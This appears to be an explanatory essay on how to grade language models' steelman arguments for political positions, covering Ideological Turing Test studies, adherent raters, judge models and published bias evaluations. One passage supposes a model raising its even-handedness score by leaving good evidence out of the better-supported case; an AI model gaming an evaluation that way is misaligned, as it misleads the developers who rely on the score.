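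Whether adherents agree with an argument depends mostly on how common the reason behind it is. One argument against vaccination is "I am scared of needles". Someone who refused the vaccine for that reason will agree with it, though it is hardly the strongest case against vaccines. A person who refused out of distrust of drug companies will probably disagree, even though the argument accurately describes other people's reasons. The researchers likewise note that imitators should know the most frequently offered reasons, because a random sample of adherents is most likely to agree with those.

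The Leave slogans could easily pass this test. Draft B would do well too, since many Leave voters would say each of its sentences about laws, borders and money. Draft C would be awkward to enter because its argument runs through several steps, and a sentence about who can propose the repeal of an EU law isn't a reason a voter would agree or disagree with on its own.

The researchers also edited the arguments before anyone rated them. Some writers had used the third person, so the researchers changed "they might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles". Many had added sarcastic or insulting remarks about their opponents. One described vaccine refusers as idiots who believed the jab would make them magnetic, and the researchers removed the insult but kept the belief about magnetism.

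This suited the researchers' purpose, because a stray "they" would have revealed that the writer was an outsider. But it probably raised the pass rates, and it removed the kind of contempt that adherents notice most easily. Draft A refers to Leave voters as "they" throughout. In the first person, it would begin "I voted to leave because I wanted fewer foreigners around me", which a Leave voter would probably still reject, though perhaps with less annoyance. Graders need to see any contempt in a model's text for the people whose case it is supposed to make.

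### Two experiments that found worse imitations

Yeomans (2022) found in *The straw man effect* that partisans had only a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' arguments. He asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the 2010 American health insurance law, to describe the most common arguments for and against it, and paid them according to how well they did. He used language-processing algorithms to compare these imitations with genuine arguments. The imitations of opponents were generally less extreme than what opponents actually said. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not the other side.

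An experiment from 1972 gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Robyn Dawes and two colleagues asked students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements written for their own side. In *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan quotes a summary of the results by the psychologist Clark McCauley. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements written by doves as too extreme, and 11 of 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by fellow doves.

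Hawks rejected 40 per cent of the imitations as too extreme, but they also rejected more than a quarter of the genuine statements by fellow hawks, which is the essential baseline. McCauley says that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme hawks were, and that hawks exaggerated only weakly. On the counts alone, the evidence that doves exaggerated looks weaker than that. A simple test comparing 16 of 40 with 11 of 40 gives a p-value of about 0.24, although the original analysis may have used more of the data.

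These experiments seem to contradict the ones in which imitators did well, and also each other, since Dawes's imitators were too extreme and Yeomans's were not extreme enough. Mastroianni and his co-authors suggest that other studies may disagree because they chose different issues, or because listing arguments is a different task from writing a whole statement. Both explanations are plausible. Most Americans constantly hear what Democrats and Republicans stand for, but they are less familiar with the arguments about a complicated health insurance law.

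The method of judging the imitations probably explains more. Yeomans's participants also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations, so his imitators might have passed if the test were whether readers could tell the difference. He judged them poor because he used software to compare the texts. Software also found differences in the Democrat and Republican statements, where human readers had found none. On this reading, the two experiments agree fairly well that people's imitations of their opponents differ from the real thing in ways that software can measure but most readers don't notice.

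The conflict over extremeness may have a similar explanation. Dawes counted the statements that hawks and doves personally found too extreme. Yeomans compared imitations with what partisans write, which can be fiercer than most of their own side would like. A moderate imitation of an angry argument would therefore score badly on Yeomans's measure and perhaps well on Dawes's. This is only a guess, because the two teams also worked half a century apart, one studying students and the other a national policy debate.

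Payment doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Yeomans offered incentives and found poor imitation, while Brand and her co-authors paid a flat £1.75 for about ten minutes' work and found fairly good imitation. Effort and knowledge don't make people much better at imitation. In the British study, people who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass under the relative criterion. Among Mastroianni's writers, committed partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. Nobody has yet scored one set of imitations in all these ways, which would settle much of the disagreement.

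### What carries over to a language model

The imitators in all four experiments were human, and their pass rates are a poor target for a model. When a hurried stranger lists three reasons for leaving the EU, Leave voters agree with them about two thirds of the time. A current language model has been trained on far more Leave arguments than that stranger has read, so it would be surprising if it couldn't list reasons that Leave voters agree with. A developer would therefore learn very little from a test at this level about whether the model had found the strongest case.

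Indistinguishability is also harder to interpret when the imitator is a machine. Mastroianni collected his statements before ChatGPT existed, so suspicious readers only had to look for human imitators. A Leave voter today might correctly mark draft B as fake because it sounds like a chatbot, without noticing anything wrong with its account of Leave. A model's style can be changed, and Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73 per cent of games when it was told to play a particular character. But passing for human doesn't show that a model understands Brexit.

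The same body of work shows why the human baseline should also apply to steelman tests. With the best instructions its testers could find, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games. That is just short of a 50 per cent pass mark, but well below the 66 per cent that real people achieved in the same game.

Some researchers check model-written arguments without asking adherents. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) generated arguments on 62 political propositions to suit different ideological profiles, then checked by hand that each argument took the intended side and matched its profile. This check is enough for an experiment that needs recognizably left-wing and right-wing text, but it doesn't establish that people on the left or right would accept the arguments as their own.

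Baselines matter most when a developer wants to know whether a model treats two sides equally. Suppose a model writes a case for veganism and a case against it, and each side's adherents rate the case for their own position. Vegans give theirs 5.8, and non-vegans give theirs 4.5. Compared with the baselines from the British study, the case for veganism scores 0.2 points below what vegans write for themselves, while the case against it matches what non-vegans write. Any slant is therefore against veganism, although the raw scores make the model look biased towards it.

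The developer would still have to decide whether 4.5 is good enough, since it equals the baseline only because non-vegans are so lukewarm about their own side's arguments. The developer could also require a minimum average rating, such as 5 ("somewhat agree"). The case against veganism would then fail even though it is as good as the human ones. That seems right if the prompt asked for the strongest case, which probably wouldn't leave its own side indifferent. Alternatively, the developer could take the baseline from the best published arguments for eating meat, as with the Leave essays.

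## Adherents as raters: who counts and how far to trust them

The baseline depends on which adherents a developer recruits. Leave voters include people who have hardly thought about the EU since 2016, activists who campaigned for years, and academics who have written books on parliamentary sovereignty. These groups would probably disagree about whether draft B or draft C makes the better case.

### Ordinary voters, activists and theorists

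Self-identified adherents are people who say they hold a position. They are easy to find, because online panels ask members about their opinions and researchers can filter by the answers. But the label includes many people who barely hold the view, like the lukewarm non-vegans in the British experiment. It can also go out of date, as it has for some people who voted Leave and later changed their minds.

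Party labels are a poor guide to a rater's position on a particular issue. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked each of 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues from a list of 20, using one standard survey question per issue. Many people gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, and their views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general left–right divide. A developer should therefore ask raters the question in the prompt, such as whether the UK was right to leave the EU, rather than infer their answer from their party or from how they voted ten years ago.

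Committed adherents hold the position strongly or have acted on it. A confidence question, like the seven-point one Brand and colleagues asked their writers, would identify them. They seem more likely than lukewarm voters to notice a missing reason, but also more likely to treat a survey as a chance to campaign.

Expert adherents know the best arguments for the position and the best replies to objections. A theorist who voted Leave could say whether draft C answers the most serious objection or only an easy one. But experts are scarce, and they have their own theories to defend, so one might mark draft C down for relying on a rival account of democracy.

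Ordinary voters may well prefer B, because it gives their reasons in familiar words, and wording matters to them. In *Brexit Behaviourally*, Fras surveyed more than 450 Leave voters, who found "Take Back Control" four times as effective as "Take Control". Most of them also thought that £4,300 per household per year was less than £350 million per week, when it is about six times as much. These were the best-known figures of the campaign. The first was a Treasury estimate of the cost of leaving, and the second was the Leave campaign's claim about payments to the EU. The mistake is forgivable, since few people know how many households there are, but someone who makes it can't judge how strong an argument about the budget is.

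There is some evidence that the public wants more than B, though. When Stray and colleagues asked people what they disliked about answers they had rated badly, their complaints included generic talking points and oversimplification.

A developer can use different kinds of adherents for different questions. Ordinary voters are the right people to say whether a position is theirs, while experts can better judge whether someone has already made a stronger argument for it. The research described below used only members of the general public, so we can only guess how much experts would differ.

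### When adherents disagree about their reasons

Sanders (2017) analysed the texts of the Leave and Remain campaigns and found that Remain concentrated on a few economic topics, while Leave spread its effort over many policies. Leave voters might therefore disagree more than Remain voters about what counts as a good argument for their side.

Brand and colleagues' ratings don't support this. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average, was 1.45 when Leave voters rated Leave arguments and 1.73 when Remain voters rated Remain arguments. The difference may come from the particular arguments people wrote, but it is still a reason not to guess how divided voters are from how varied their campaign was.

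A better method is to find the divisions from what adherents themselves accept. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this for 60 contested questions. The Overton window is the range of opinions that people treat as reasonable, and an answer has Overton pluralism if it includes all of them. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the census on age, sex, ethnicity and party. Each person took three questions and did three things for each:

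1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on how far it represented their perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, marking whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral.

The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike. This gave six groups on gun control, and the largest, about 61 per cent of people, wanted stricter laws. An answer covered a group's viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. A model's score was the share of viewpoints its answers covered, averaged over the questions. An answer that covered two of the six viewpoints on gun control would score 0.33.

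The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score only to 0.69. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, only one model beat a hypothetical answer that always represented only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a viewpoint don't necessarily agree on whether an answer represents it, which makes it hard for a large group to reach an average of 4.

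Low coverage isn't always a fault in a steelman. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates coverage from validity, where *H* is the set of views that people actually support and *M* is the set in the model's answer:

coverage = (views in both *M* and *H*) / (views in *H*)

validity = (views in both *M* and *H*) / (views in *M*)

The same formulas work for reasons. Suppose Leave voters fall into three groups, who care most about laws, borders and money respectively. Draft B gives all three reasons, so its coverage and validity are both 1. Draft C gives only the first, so its coverage is 1/3, but its validity is 1 because some Leave voters do hold that reason. C can still be a strong case, since a strong case can leave out reasons as long as it doesn't invent any. Draft A describes motives that few Leave voters would accept as their reasons, so it scores about 0 on both.

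A Leave voter who reads the whole Brexit answer might rate it 3 out of 5 for representing their view just because half of it argues for Remain. To address this, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports rewording the question in its version of the benchmark to ask whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. With a steelman, it is easier to show Leave voters only the Leave half.

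### Positions with few adherents

The benchmark's figures also show that a general sample can include very few adherents of a minority view. The 1,208 participants took three questions each, so each question had about 60 people. On gun control, about 5 per cent of them, or three people, held a mixed position that accepted some regulation. With so few raters, one careless rating could decide whether a model was judged to have represented that view.

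Filtering a panel for adherents helps when a position is moderately rare. Brand and colleagues found 200 vegans and 200 opponents of Covid vaccines to rate arguments. For rarer views, a developer might have to recruit through campaign groups or congregations, which would supply committed members but miss people who hold the view quietly. Some positions have no living adherents, so someone would have to judge the steelman from what past adherents wrote.

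Stray and colleagues discuss a rule for deciding which positions an answer to an open question should include. If the answer has room for *k* sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population gets one. The rule doesn't help with the ordinary request for the best case for a view that one person in a thousand holds.

### What the public thinks of models' answers

In the study by Stray and colleagues, each participant read one answer on each of their four issues and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). Five models wrote answers in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote a case for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side.

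| Answer by GPT 5.4 | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| The conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The first two rows are close to what a grader of steelmen wants, since they show how much people approved of a one-sided case for their own position. Both sides approved of their own case about equally, at close to "agree". These ratings give no sign that the model argued one side less acceptably than the other, although its default answers scored higher with liberals (0.72) than with conservatives (0.60). But nobody rated human-written arguments alongside the model's, so the scores have no baseline.

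A larger study measured perceived slant instead of approval. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed people pairs of answers without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning.

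Perceived slant measures how the two sides of an answer compare, so it is a poor guide to how good either side is. An answer made of Leave A and Remain A might look neutral because it is equally insulting to both sides. A refusal has no slant either. In the same study, telling the models to be neutral made their answers look less slanted, especially to Republicans, but it also made them more ambivalent, and hedging can hide a slant without improving the arguments. Conversely, an answer with an excellent case for Leave and an even better one for Remain could look slanted to many readers, though it would serve a Leave voter better than two weak paragraphs.

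Developers can use slant ratings to notice when one side may be getting worse treatment, and adherents of that side can then check whether the model's case for it is weak. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant ratings for seven models on 15 shared questions, and found that the models people saw as more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, chance would produce a correlation that strong more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence at most.

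### What distorts adherents' ratings

**Expressive responding** happens when people answer a survey to show which side they are on rather than to report what they think. Brand and colleagues mention it as a known problem with polarized groups but didn't test for it. One of Stray's participants came close to it when judging a balanced answer about school vouchers: "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative case. The researchers attribute large drops like this to people objecting to the other side appearing at all. These people may have been sincere, but they were judging the issue rather than the answer.

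In the same study, ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion correlated strongly, which is more worrying for anyone who plans to ask adherents several questions. The researchers think the ratings all measured one thing, which they call ideologically motivated approval. If so, a Leave voter who likes a draft will call it recognizable, well stated and strong without considering each quality separately. The problem isn't quite that bad, because in one comparison people liked an answer less but still rated it about as fair. Moving from a one-sided answer to a balanced one lowered approval by several points but reduced ratings of fairness by 2 per cent at most.

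**Flattery and extremeness.** The table shows that people prefer answers that take their side, but only by six points in a hundred over the balanced answer. That study didn't test praise for the reader, as in the flattering Leave draft, so how much praise would help a draft is unknown. The Vietnam experiment suggests that extremeness would hurt a draft, since hawks often found even fellow hawks too extreme. Committed activists might object less.

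Models can also adapt to their audience. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover a narrower range of views once they are given the user's beliefs. A developer should therefore have the model write its drafts before giving it any information about the rater.

**Dislike of text believed to be AI-written.** Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found in *A moral Turing test* that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. People showed no overall preference for text that humans had written, and they preferred the AI's reasoning in the hardest moral dilemmas.

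In *The Moral Turing Test*, a preprint by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), people and two GPT-3.5 models answered 60 questions, from when to buy a computer to whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. A new group of 230 participants read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time for the older model and 71 per cent for the newer one. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the text and add typos, accuracy fell below 60 per cent but stayed above chance.

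It isn't clear that suspicion caused the disagreement. The researchers recorded what participants believed about the source but didn't manipulate those beliefs, so some people may have disliked an answer first and then decided that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues raise a similar possibility. Randomly labelling the same text "human" or "AI" would separate the two explanations. The models are also several generations old, and they often repeated the question ("it is appropriate because…"), which made their answers easy to spot.

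Participants associated formal reasoning and cost-benefit language with machines, which could matter in the Brexit example. Draft C is the Leave draft most likely to look machine-written because it proceeds in orderly steps. Remain's familiar case might suffer too, since it relies heavily on trade. Some of Stray's participants separately complained that weighing costs and benefits in moral questions felt dehumanizing, so they may dislike the type of argument as much as its presumed author.

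People with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. This effect doesn't explain the slant study very well, because many Democrats said that the models leaned toward their own party. Westwood and his colleagues also chose topics that depend more on values than on facts, so people had fewer chances to mistake an accurate fact for slant.

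The effect is more dangerous when a steelman concedes something. Draft B admits that trade with Europe may be harder now, and draft C accepts that the country may be somewhat poorer. A committed Leave voter could take either concession for Remain propaganda and mark down the more honest draft. Stray and colleagues hope that using both sides as judges will help, because adherents should object to weak arguments for their own position while opponents object to misleading ones. They haven't tested this, but it is easy to have a few Remain voters flag doubtful claims in the Leave drafts for someone to check.

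### How many ratings a comparison needs

In the British experiment, Remain voters' imitations of Leave arguments averaged 4.97, which was 0.26 points below the 5.23 average for genuine Leave arguments. The standard deviation was 1.74 for the imitations and 1.45 for the genuine arguments. How many ratings would a developer need to detect a gap of that size?

The usual aim is 80 per cent power, which means that a study would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With the conventional 5 per cent significance level and independent ratings, the number needed in each group is:

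n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.45² + 1.74²) / 0.26² ≈ 7.84 × 5.13 / 0.0676 ≈ 595

So about 600 ratings of genuine arguments and 600 of imitations would be enough. Brand and colleagues paid £1.75 for a session of 60 ratings. At that rate, 1,200 ratings would take 20 sessions and cost £35, before the panel's fees.

That is too optimistic, because the ratings wouldn't be independent. Each group's 600 ratings would come from only ten people, each giving 60. If two of the ten marked everything 1.3 points higher than the others, they alone would create a gap of 0.26.

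The price also applies only to comparing two large collections of short arguments. Grading a single draft this precisely takes 600 different Leave voters, since nobody can usefully rate the same draft twice. If each voter can read and rate ten paragraph-length drafts in a session, each draft needs 60 sessions, which cost £105. Testing one model on both sides of 1,000 questions would then cost about £210,000, plus the cost of rating the baseline. Training would be too expensive. If a model wrote eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, with two cases in each answer, rating them at the same rate would cost nearly £17 million.

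Having the same people rate both the draft and the genuine arguments saves money because fewer raters are needed. A generous rater tends to score both higher, so the generosity largely cancels out when the two ratings are compared. If we guess that a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 300 voters would be enough instead of two groups of 600.

Larger gaps take far fewer ratings to detect. A gap of a full point needs only about 40 ratings in each group, and draft A would probably fall short by more than that. Collecting 40 is realistic even when a position has few adherents. Developers can therefore afford to use human raters to catch straw men, but choosing between good drafts this way is expensive. In training, developers will mostly have to rely on models that predict adherents' ratings, and use real adherents to check a sample of the predictions.

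### A rating protocol

Here is a procedure for the Leave half of the answer. The Remain half needs the same procedure with Remain voters.

1. Recruit people who say that the UK was right to leave, and record how confident they are. Before they see any drafts, have them write down their main reason, so that the results can be broken down by reason afterwards.
2. Mix the model's drafts with genuine Leave arguments of similar length, some by ordinary voters and some from the best published essays. Show them in random order, and tell raters that they will learn the sources at the end.
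3. Correct typos and obvious formatting in all the texts, but leave any contempt in.
4. Ask the questions below on separate pages. If the budget allows, put the questions about endorsement and strength to different people, so that liking a draft doesn't settle both answers. Give the strength question to a small panel of experts as well.
5. At the very end, ask who or what they think wrote each text.

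| Standard | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Does this text argue for a position you hold? | Yes or no |
| Endorsement | How well does it state the case for that position? | 0 to 10 |
| Strength | How hard would it be for a fair-minded opponent to answer it? | 0 to 10 |

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people compared ten pairs of moral explanations, assuming that humans had written them all. The researchers revealed only afterwards that a computer had written some, and then asked people to guess which. This order kept opinions about AI out of the quality ratings.

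The choice of genuine arguments matters as well. In that experiment, undergraduates wrote the human explanations and GPT-4 wrote the others. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's good results to style. If a polished draft C beats a hurried comment from a website, the developer learns little about the draft's argument, so the mix needs published essays too.

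The developer should subtract each rater's average mark for the genuine arguments from that rater's mark for the draft, then average the differences across raters. The developer should report this separately for voters who care most about laws, about borders and about money, because a draft could do well overall and still do badly with one group. The last step is to check the raters' guesses about authorship. If a draft scored badly only among people who thought a machine wrote it, the developer can have someone rewrite it in a plainer style without changing the argument, then test it on new voters.

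## Judge models as stand-ins for adherents

Having adherents rate a draft costs about £105, so they can rate only a sample of a model's answers, and a judge model has to score the rest. A developer can set up the judge in three ways, which differ in how much information the judge gets about the adherents it replaces.

| Setup | What the judge model gets | Example for a Leave draft |
|---|---|---|
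| General rubric | A definition of a good or fair answer | "Is this case as good as the one for Remain?" |
| Simulated adherent | An instruction to play an adherent | "You voted Leave. How well does this state your case?" |
| Trained predictor | Training on many real adherents' ratings | The draft, perhaps with one voter's opinion attached |

### How Anthropic compares two answers

In its 2025 post, Anthropic adopted the Ideological Turing Test as an aim, but it measures political bias with a different test, called Paired Prompts. This test gives a model two requests on one topic from opposite sides. A Brexit pair might be "argue that Britain was right to leave the EU" and "argue that Britain was wrong to leave the EU", although Anthropic's topics come mostly from American politics. Combining 150 topics with nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories, gives 1,350 pairs.

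The scoring works like this, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes published with the code:

1. The model under test answers each request separately.
2. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers. For arguments, it considers evidence, such as statistics and expert testimony, and persuasiveness, which includes emotional resonance and rhetorical devices.
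3. The judge has three options: answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful.
4. Anthropic reads off the probability that the judge gives to "similarly helpful". The pair counts as even-handed if this is above 0.5.
5. The model's score is the percentage of pairs that count as even-handed.

A judge that assigns a probability of 0.55 to "similarly helpful" and 0.45 to "the Remain answer is better" therefore produces the same result as a judge that is certain of the first verdict.

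Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. The conditions differed because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one.

Anthropic scores refusals and caveats separately. The judge rates caveats from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Answers likely to get a 4 or 5 count towards a measure called "opposing perspectives", on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46 per cent. Anthropic takes a high figure to mean that a model often considers counterarguments. In a steelman it could be a bad sign, since someone who asks for the case for a position doesn't want it repeatedly qualified. But some of the prompts ask for an analysis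 of the evidence, where caveats are appropriate.

### Two bad answers can tie

Leave A and Remain A are equally insulting, so a judge could reasonably call them similarly helpful and count the pair as even-handed. Another model might answer the Brexit pair with Leave B, which most Leave voters should endorse, and Remain C, which is a strong case for Remain. A judge that rates C as the better argument will mark this pair as uneven. The model that insults both sides then scores higher than the one that gives each side a decent case.

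Anthropic wants each side to recognize and support the model's account of its views, but Paired Prompts only tests whether the model treats the two sides similarly. No one from either side judges how well the model makes their case.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. In one of Anthropic's examples of a failure, a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. The paragraphs are good evidence that the model could have written a better answer for the second position. Llama 4's score of 66 per cent therefore counts against it, whereas Gemini could have scored 97 per cent with either excellent or thin answers.

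The two cases also shouldn't always have equally good evidence, because on some topics one side has much better statistics. Since the judge compares evidence, a model could improve its score by leaving good evidence out of the better-supported case. The headline percentage also doesn't show which side the failures hurt. A model that fails a third of its pairs might be unfair to conservatives in all of those, or to each side equally often.

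### OpenAI's exception for one-sided requests

A month before Anthropic's post, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described an evaluation that scores single answers instead of pairs. It has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unevenly, and refusing without a good reason. It then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

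OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, on a scale where zero is perfect, and that angrily liberal questions pulled answers furthest from objectivity. It also wrote reference answers, which didn't score a perfect zero either, and used them to check the judge's scores while refining the instructions. These answers illustrate OpenAI's own standard of objectivity, so the check shows whether the judge agrees with OpenAI.

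Uneven coverage counts as bias only when a topic has several legitimate viewpoints and the user hasn't asked for just one. This exception is sensible, because someone who asks for the case for leaving shouldn't get half an essay on why to stay. But it means the coverage criterion doesn't apply to a one-sided steelman, however weak, and Anthropic's pairs include requests for just one side.

For the two-sided Brexit prompt, OpenAI's coverage criterion applies, and the judge should flag an answer that omits one side or gives it far less space. It might not flag Leave A, because the criterion about dismissive language covers only the user's own viewpoint, and someone who asks a neutral question hasn't expressed one.

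### What agreement between judges establishes

To check its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed in 92 per cent of cases, and with Claude Opus 4.1 in 94 per cent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time.

These figures look high partly because most pairs counted as even-handed, so two judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

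kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 90 per cent of pairs even-handed, they will agree by chance on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Observed agreement of 92 per cent gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Anthropic reports kappas of 0.55 for Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 and 0.76 for Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.1, and calls both moderate. It advises comparing the models' agreement with the human figure rather than taking either number at face value.

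The disagreements between the two judges are few but important, because they concern how much an unequal argument matters, which is a large part of grading a steelman. In an appendix to its post, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but never dealt with the request, and pairs in which both answers were helpful but one argued with more depth and evidence. Claude failed such pairs, although both judges had the same instructions. The judges' results differed most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

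Even perfect agreement would only show that the judges are consistent. Two judges trained on the same hostile newspaper columns about Leave voters could agree that draft A describes those voters fairly. *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter essay by one of the researchers behind the study of perceived slant, reports that models' ratings of slant often differed from the American public's. The public rated Grok the most left-leaning model in that study, though Grok 4 did very well on Paired Prompts. These results can both be right, because the public rated answers to neutral questions, while Anthropic's judge compared answers to opposing requests.

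The essay's author also objects to companies grading their own models, because he thinks the public won't trust the results. He discloses paid advisory work for Meta on unrelated matters. In this case, self-grading didn't obviously help Anthropic, since its judge rated Gemini and Grok slightly higher than both Claude models.

There is still a good case for judge models. Having adherents rate all 16,200 answers from the six models in Anthropic's test would cost about £1.7 million. A judge can repeat the whole test with the same instructions, and more consistently than people, who may get bored or use the survey to campaign. It can also score arguments for positions with no living adherents. If the developer has measured its errors, an inexpensive judge is more useful than an ideal panel that nobody can afford to recruit.

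### Telling the judge to be a Leave voter

The simplest way to include adherents, whom a general rubric leaves out, is to describe one in the judge model's prompt. For example, the developer writes "You are a 62-year-old from Lincolnshire who voted Leave", adds the draft, and asks how well it states the case for leaving the EU. Repeating this with different descriptions produces a simulated panel, but its members may respond the way other people imagine Leave voters would.

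Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested something close to this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, with 3,200 human participants. Members of a group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four language models also answered after being told to take on the identity. The researchers then used six measures to compare the models' answers with those of members and outsiders and see which were closer.

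On a question about what life is like for the group, the simulated White person was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models times six measures), the simulated person with impaired vision in 18, and the simulated non-binary person in 16. On questions such as one about immigration policy, the simulated White person was closer to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and the person with impaired vision in 27. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

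Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Similarly, a model might learn about "Leave voters" largely from journalists and opponents, so its simulated Leave voter might accept draft A. The problem could be smaller in politics, because people often say how they voted before giving their reasons. Wang and colleagues didn't test political groups, and they used models from 2023, so both possibilities are guesses.

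The second problem is that simulated members of a group are too alike. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours the typical member. This makes a simulated panel look more precise than it is. Real Leave voters' ratings of Leave arguments had a standard deviation of 1.45, so the average of 600 independent ratings would have a standard error of 1.45/√600, or about 0.06. If simulated ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.01. The developer would then have a precise estimate of the model's prediction for a typical Leave voter, but little information about Leave voters with other concerns.

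Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, but neither real nor simulated identities changed the answers much in those tasks, so there was little to misportray. Giving a draft a mark out of ten resembles those tasks, except that political approval does vary with identity. Stray and colleagues found that conservatives approved of GPT 5.4's conservative case far more than liberals did. Where Wang and colleagues did find misportrayal, using names associated with a group instead of naming the group reduced it, and more random sampling made the answers more varied, but neither solved the problem.

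### Giving the judge a real person to imitate

A developer can have the judge model stand in for an actual participant instead of the imaginary man from Lincolnshire. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this to automate their benchmark, in which people had rated to what extent models' answers represented their views. Their best method gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Gemini then predicted how the person had rated another answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

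The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ones, where 1 means the same order. This is good enough to sort models roughly, but two rankings of eight models could correlate that well even if seven were out of place, six by one position and one by two. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the automated version to narrow down the candidates before a full human study, which seems the right use. The correlation doesn't show whether the judge can tell if Leave voters would accept a particular draft.

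This judge also still needs adherents, because someone has to recruit participants and collect their ratings for every new question. Much of the judge's accuracy may come from those ratings, so the researchers compared it with simpler methods. One finds the most similar answer the person has already rated and copies its rating. If the judge can't clearly beat that method, it isn't worth the expense.

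The validation may no longer hold if a developer rewords the prompt. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* acknowledges that its reworded question, about whether an answer includes a person's perspective, measures something different from the original. The human ratings behind the 0.88 are responses to the original question, so a developer who uses a new one has to collect new ratings.

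### Training a judge on people's choices

A trained predictor learns directly from people's ratings, without relying on a description of those people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described an influential early example in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, was built to help people who disagree find a statement they can all accept, not to grade steelmen.

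People in the UK, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several group statements. A second model, the predictor, estimated how each person would rank them, and the system used those estimates to hold a simulated election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) sums up the predictor's task as working out whether a person with opinion X would like statement Y. A grader of steelmen needs to know something close to this, such as whether a Leave voter would like a draft steelman.

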